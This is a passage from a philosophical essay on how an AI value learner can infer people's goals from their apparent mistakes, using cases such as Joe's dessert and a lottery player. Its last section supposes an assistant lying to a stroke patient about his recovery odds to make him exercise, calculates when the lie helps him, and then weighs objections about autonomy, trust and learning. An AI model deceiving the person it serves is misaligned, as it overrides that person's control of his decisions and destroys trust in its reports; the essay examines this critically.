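The philosopher Daniel Hausman replied that we can sometimes tell what Joe really prefers without imagining an inner agent. If Joe generally cares about his health and appearance and deeply regrets his occasional sugar binges, then his health and appearance matter more to him than sweets. In *‘On the Econ within’*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) answer that Joe may also value small pleasures and think there is a place in life for spontaneity. He regrets the cake when he looks in the mirror, but if he had gone to the cafeteria with too little money for cake, he might have regretted having to eat fruit. They see no reason to think that Joe is right only when he is looking in the mirror.

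Hausman's example is persuasive if Joe regrets the cake wherever he is, even while he is still hungry. If his regret depends on his appetite, Infante and colleagues have the better argument. A learner could find out which is true by asking him at different times.

However, even if we give up on idealized reasoners, the cafeteria still has to put something at the front of the counter. Cass Sunstein and Richard Thaler made this point about cafeterias in defending policies that steer people's choices. An assistant that orders Joe's lunch has the same problem. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that AI systems should follow standards suited to their role, such as those of a good assistant, which the people affected would negotiate and agree on. Those people might agree, for instance, that an assistant should ask Joe before changing his usual order, but they would still have to decide when it should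 tell him that he seems to be making a mistake.

### The circle between goals and standards

Stich's standard provides an answer to this last question. Joe makes a mistake if his choice comes from a way of reasoning that serves his goals less well than a feasible alternative. He then has a reason to care about the correction, because it would help him get what he already values. Stich developed this standard to judge how people reason, so applying it to a value learner is an inference from his view.

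The learner has to know a person's goals to identify her mistakes, but has to identify her mistakes to find out her goals. If the woman who spends $50 a month on lottery tickets wants excitement, her way of choosing serves her well, so her purchases are not mistakes and are good evidence of that goal. If she wants to be rich, her way of choosing serves her badly, so her purchases are mistakes and are little evidence against that goal. Stich's standard will therefore seem to confirm whichever goal the learner starts with.

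A reliabilist can start more easily, because he can test a lottery player's beliefs without knowing her goals. Suppose the chance of winning the jackpot is one in 10 million. If she thinks it is one in a thousand, her belief is wrong whatever she wants, and it becomes more likely that she buys tickets to get rich. If she knows the real odds, it is more likely that she enjoys the draw, though she might also have a habit she cannot break. A pragmatist can use the same test without valuing true beliefs for their own sake. So even if Kornblith was wrong to think that people should judge their minds by how well those minds get at the truth, a learner would often have to compare people's beliefs with the truth to find out what they want.

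This helps only when a false belief is part of the explanation. Joe knows everything he needs to know about cake, so the learner must find out his goals another way.

### Ways out of the circle

The learner could ask people about their goals after giving them time to reflect. The woman with the lottery tickets might say that she is saving for a car. But her answer, like Joe's, could depend on when the learner asks. People also don't always act on principles they have sincerely adopted. Nielsen and Rehbeck's participants broke the axioms they had adopted about as often as the axioms they hadn't adopted.

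It would be better to copy the last part of that experiment. The learner could point out to her that she has spent $600 on tickets this year while trying to save for a car, and let her change her plan, her habit or neither. If she keeps both, the learner has found out that she wants the car but is willing to wait longer for it.

This resembles reflective equilibrium, since she adjusts her goals and choices until she is content with both. Stich argued that such agreement doesn't make a way of reasoning good, because a gambler can be perfectly content with a bad rule about dice. Here the learner uses the agreement only as evidence of what she wants, and she knows much more about that than the gambler knows about dice. The learner can then use Stich's standard to judge how well her reasoning serves those goals.

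We could instead correct people first and see whether they approve afterwards. This would work well for Fred, who will be glad to open box B. But the correction might change what a person wants. If Stich's Genie gave people only desires that the world already satisfied, they might all thank him, though few would have accepted the offer beforehand. People may also approve simply because the system that corrected them sounded confident.

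Engineers could check for this by adapting Nielsen and Rehbeck's control rules. In a trial, they could have a system propose some pointless corrections and see how often people approve of them. In the laboratory, people changed their choices to fit a real axiom in 47 percent of conflicts and a control rule in 20 percent, so the real axioms had some appeal of their own. For the single axiom in the online study, the two rates were equal, so a system could have learned almost nothing from people's approval. Asking people again a week later, and when they are in a different mood, would help show whether their approval lasts.

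Finally, a learner could act only where the different standards agree. The table shows what they imply about three choices.

| Standard | Fred asks for the wrong box | A woman who knows the odds buys lottery tickets for fun | Joe takes whichever dessert is in front |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | No mistake | No mistake | A mistake, but it is unclear on which occasion |
| True beliefs | Mistake | No mistake | No mistake |
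| Informed and reflective self | Mistake | Depends on what she would want on reflection | Depends on when he reflects |
| Good use of limited time | Mistake only if he could easily have checked | No mistake | Probably no mistake, since little is at stake |
| The person's own goals | Mistake only if a feasible habit would serve him better | No mistake | Depends on his goals |

The standards differ on whether Fred made a mistake, but under any of them, a system with correct information about what he wants and where it is should give him box B. A learner can therefore look for actions on which the standards agree, even where they differ on how well someone has reasoned.

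Suppose a system could intervene in 100 decisions. The standards agree on 60 of them, and intervening there gains the person 5 each time, or 300 in all. In the other 40, the system would be right 70 percent of the time, gaining 5, and wrong 30 percent of the time, losing 10, for an average gain of 0.5 and a total of 20. A cautious system that holds back in those 40 gives up only about 6 percent of the possible benefit, and if each error lost 12 instead of 10, holding back would be better. Caution gives up more when errors do little harm, and it doesn't help with Joe's lunch, because even leaving the counter as it is affects what he eats.

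### Whether a system could foster useful false beliefs

A system that judges reasoning by Stich's standard might have a reason to encourage false beliefs if they sometimes serve people's goals. Suppose a carpenter has had a stroke, and there is a 20 percent chance that daily exercises will restore the use of his hand. He will often skip the exercises if his assistant tells him the truth, but he will do them every day if it tells him the chance is 60 percent. The extra exercise is worth 10 to him, even after allowing for the effort.

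Someone then offers to buy his workshop. Compared with selling it, keeping it leaves him 15 better off if his hand recovers and 20 worse off if it does not. At the true odds, keeping it would leave him 13 worse off on average (0.2 × 15 − 0.8 × 20), so he should sell. But if he believes the assistant, he expects to gain 1 by keeping it (0.6 × 15 − 0.4 × 20) and turns the offer down. The false belief gains him 10 but loses him an average of 13 by leading him to keep the workshop.

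A system that knew about both decisions could tell him that the chance is 50 percent. He would then sell the workshop, and he might still exercise every day. If nothing else in his life depended on the belief, a pragmatist who considered only his health and money would have to say that the lie had helped him. Stich's standard does not rule out such lies in principle, but the system would have to foresee every important decision that depended on the belief, including ones the carpenter had not yet thought of.

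Lying would also make it harder for the system to learn what he wants. If he keeps the workshop because of the false figure, his choice may look like evidence that he loves carpentry. The system could allow for this if it kept a record of the lie, but another system that learned from the same choices would not have that record. Even his gratitude would be poor evidence that the lie had helped, because he might not be grateful if he knew the truth.

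Hausman and Brynn Welch object to deception on grounds that do not depend on its results. In a passage that Infante and colleagues quote, they say that rational persuasion respects a person's control over his own decisions, while deception risks "circumventing the individual's will." They were discussing government policies that steer people's choices, but the objection applies equally well to the assistant. A pragmatist can accept it if the carpenter values making his own decisions or hates being deceived, since these are among the carpenter's goals. If the carpenter cares about neither, the pragmatist has to appeal to other people's goals or to the lie's effects.

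One of those effects is on trust. If people know that their assistants exaggerate whenever it would help, they will discount what they hear, as people do with a clock they have set ten minutes fast. Hearing 60 percent might then encourage the carpenter no more than hearing the true figure. The lies would work better if the policy were secret, but then nobody could agree to it in advance.

He could, however, agree to something less than a lie. For example, he could ask the assistant not to mention the odds while he exercises, but to tell him the truth whenever he asks or has to make a decision that depends on them. He might then exercise more often, and he would still know the real odds when someone offered to buy the workshop.
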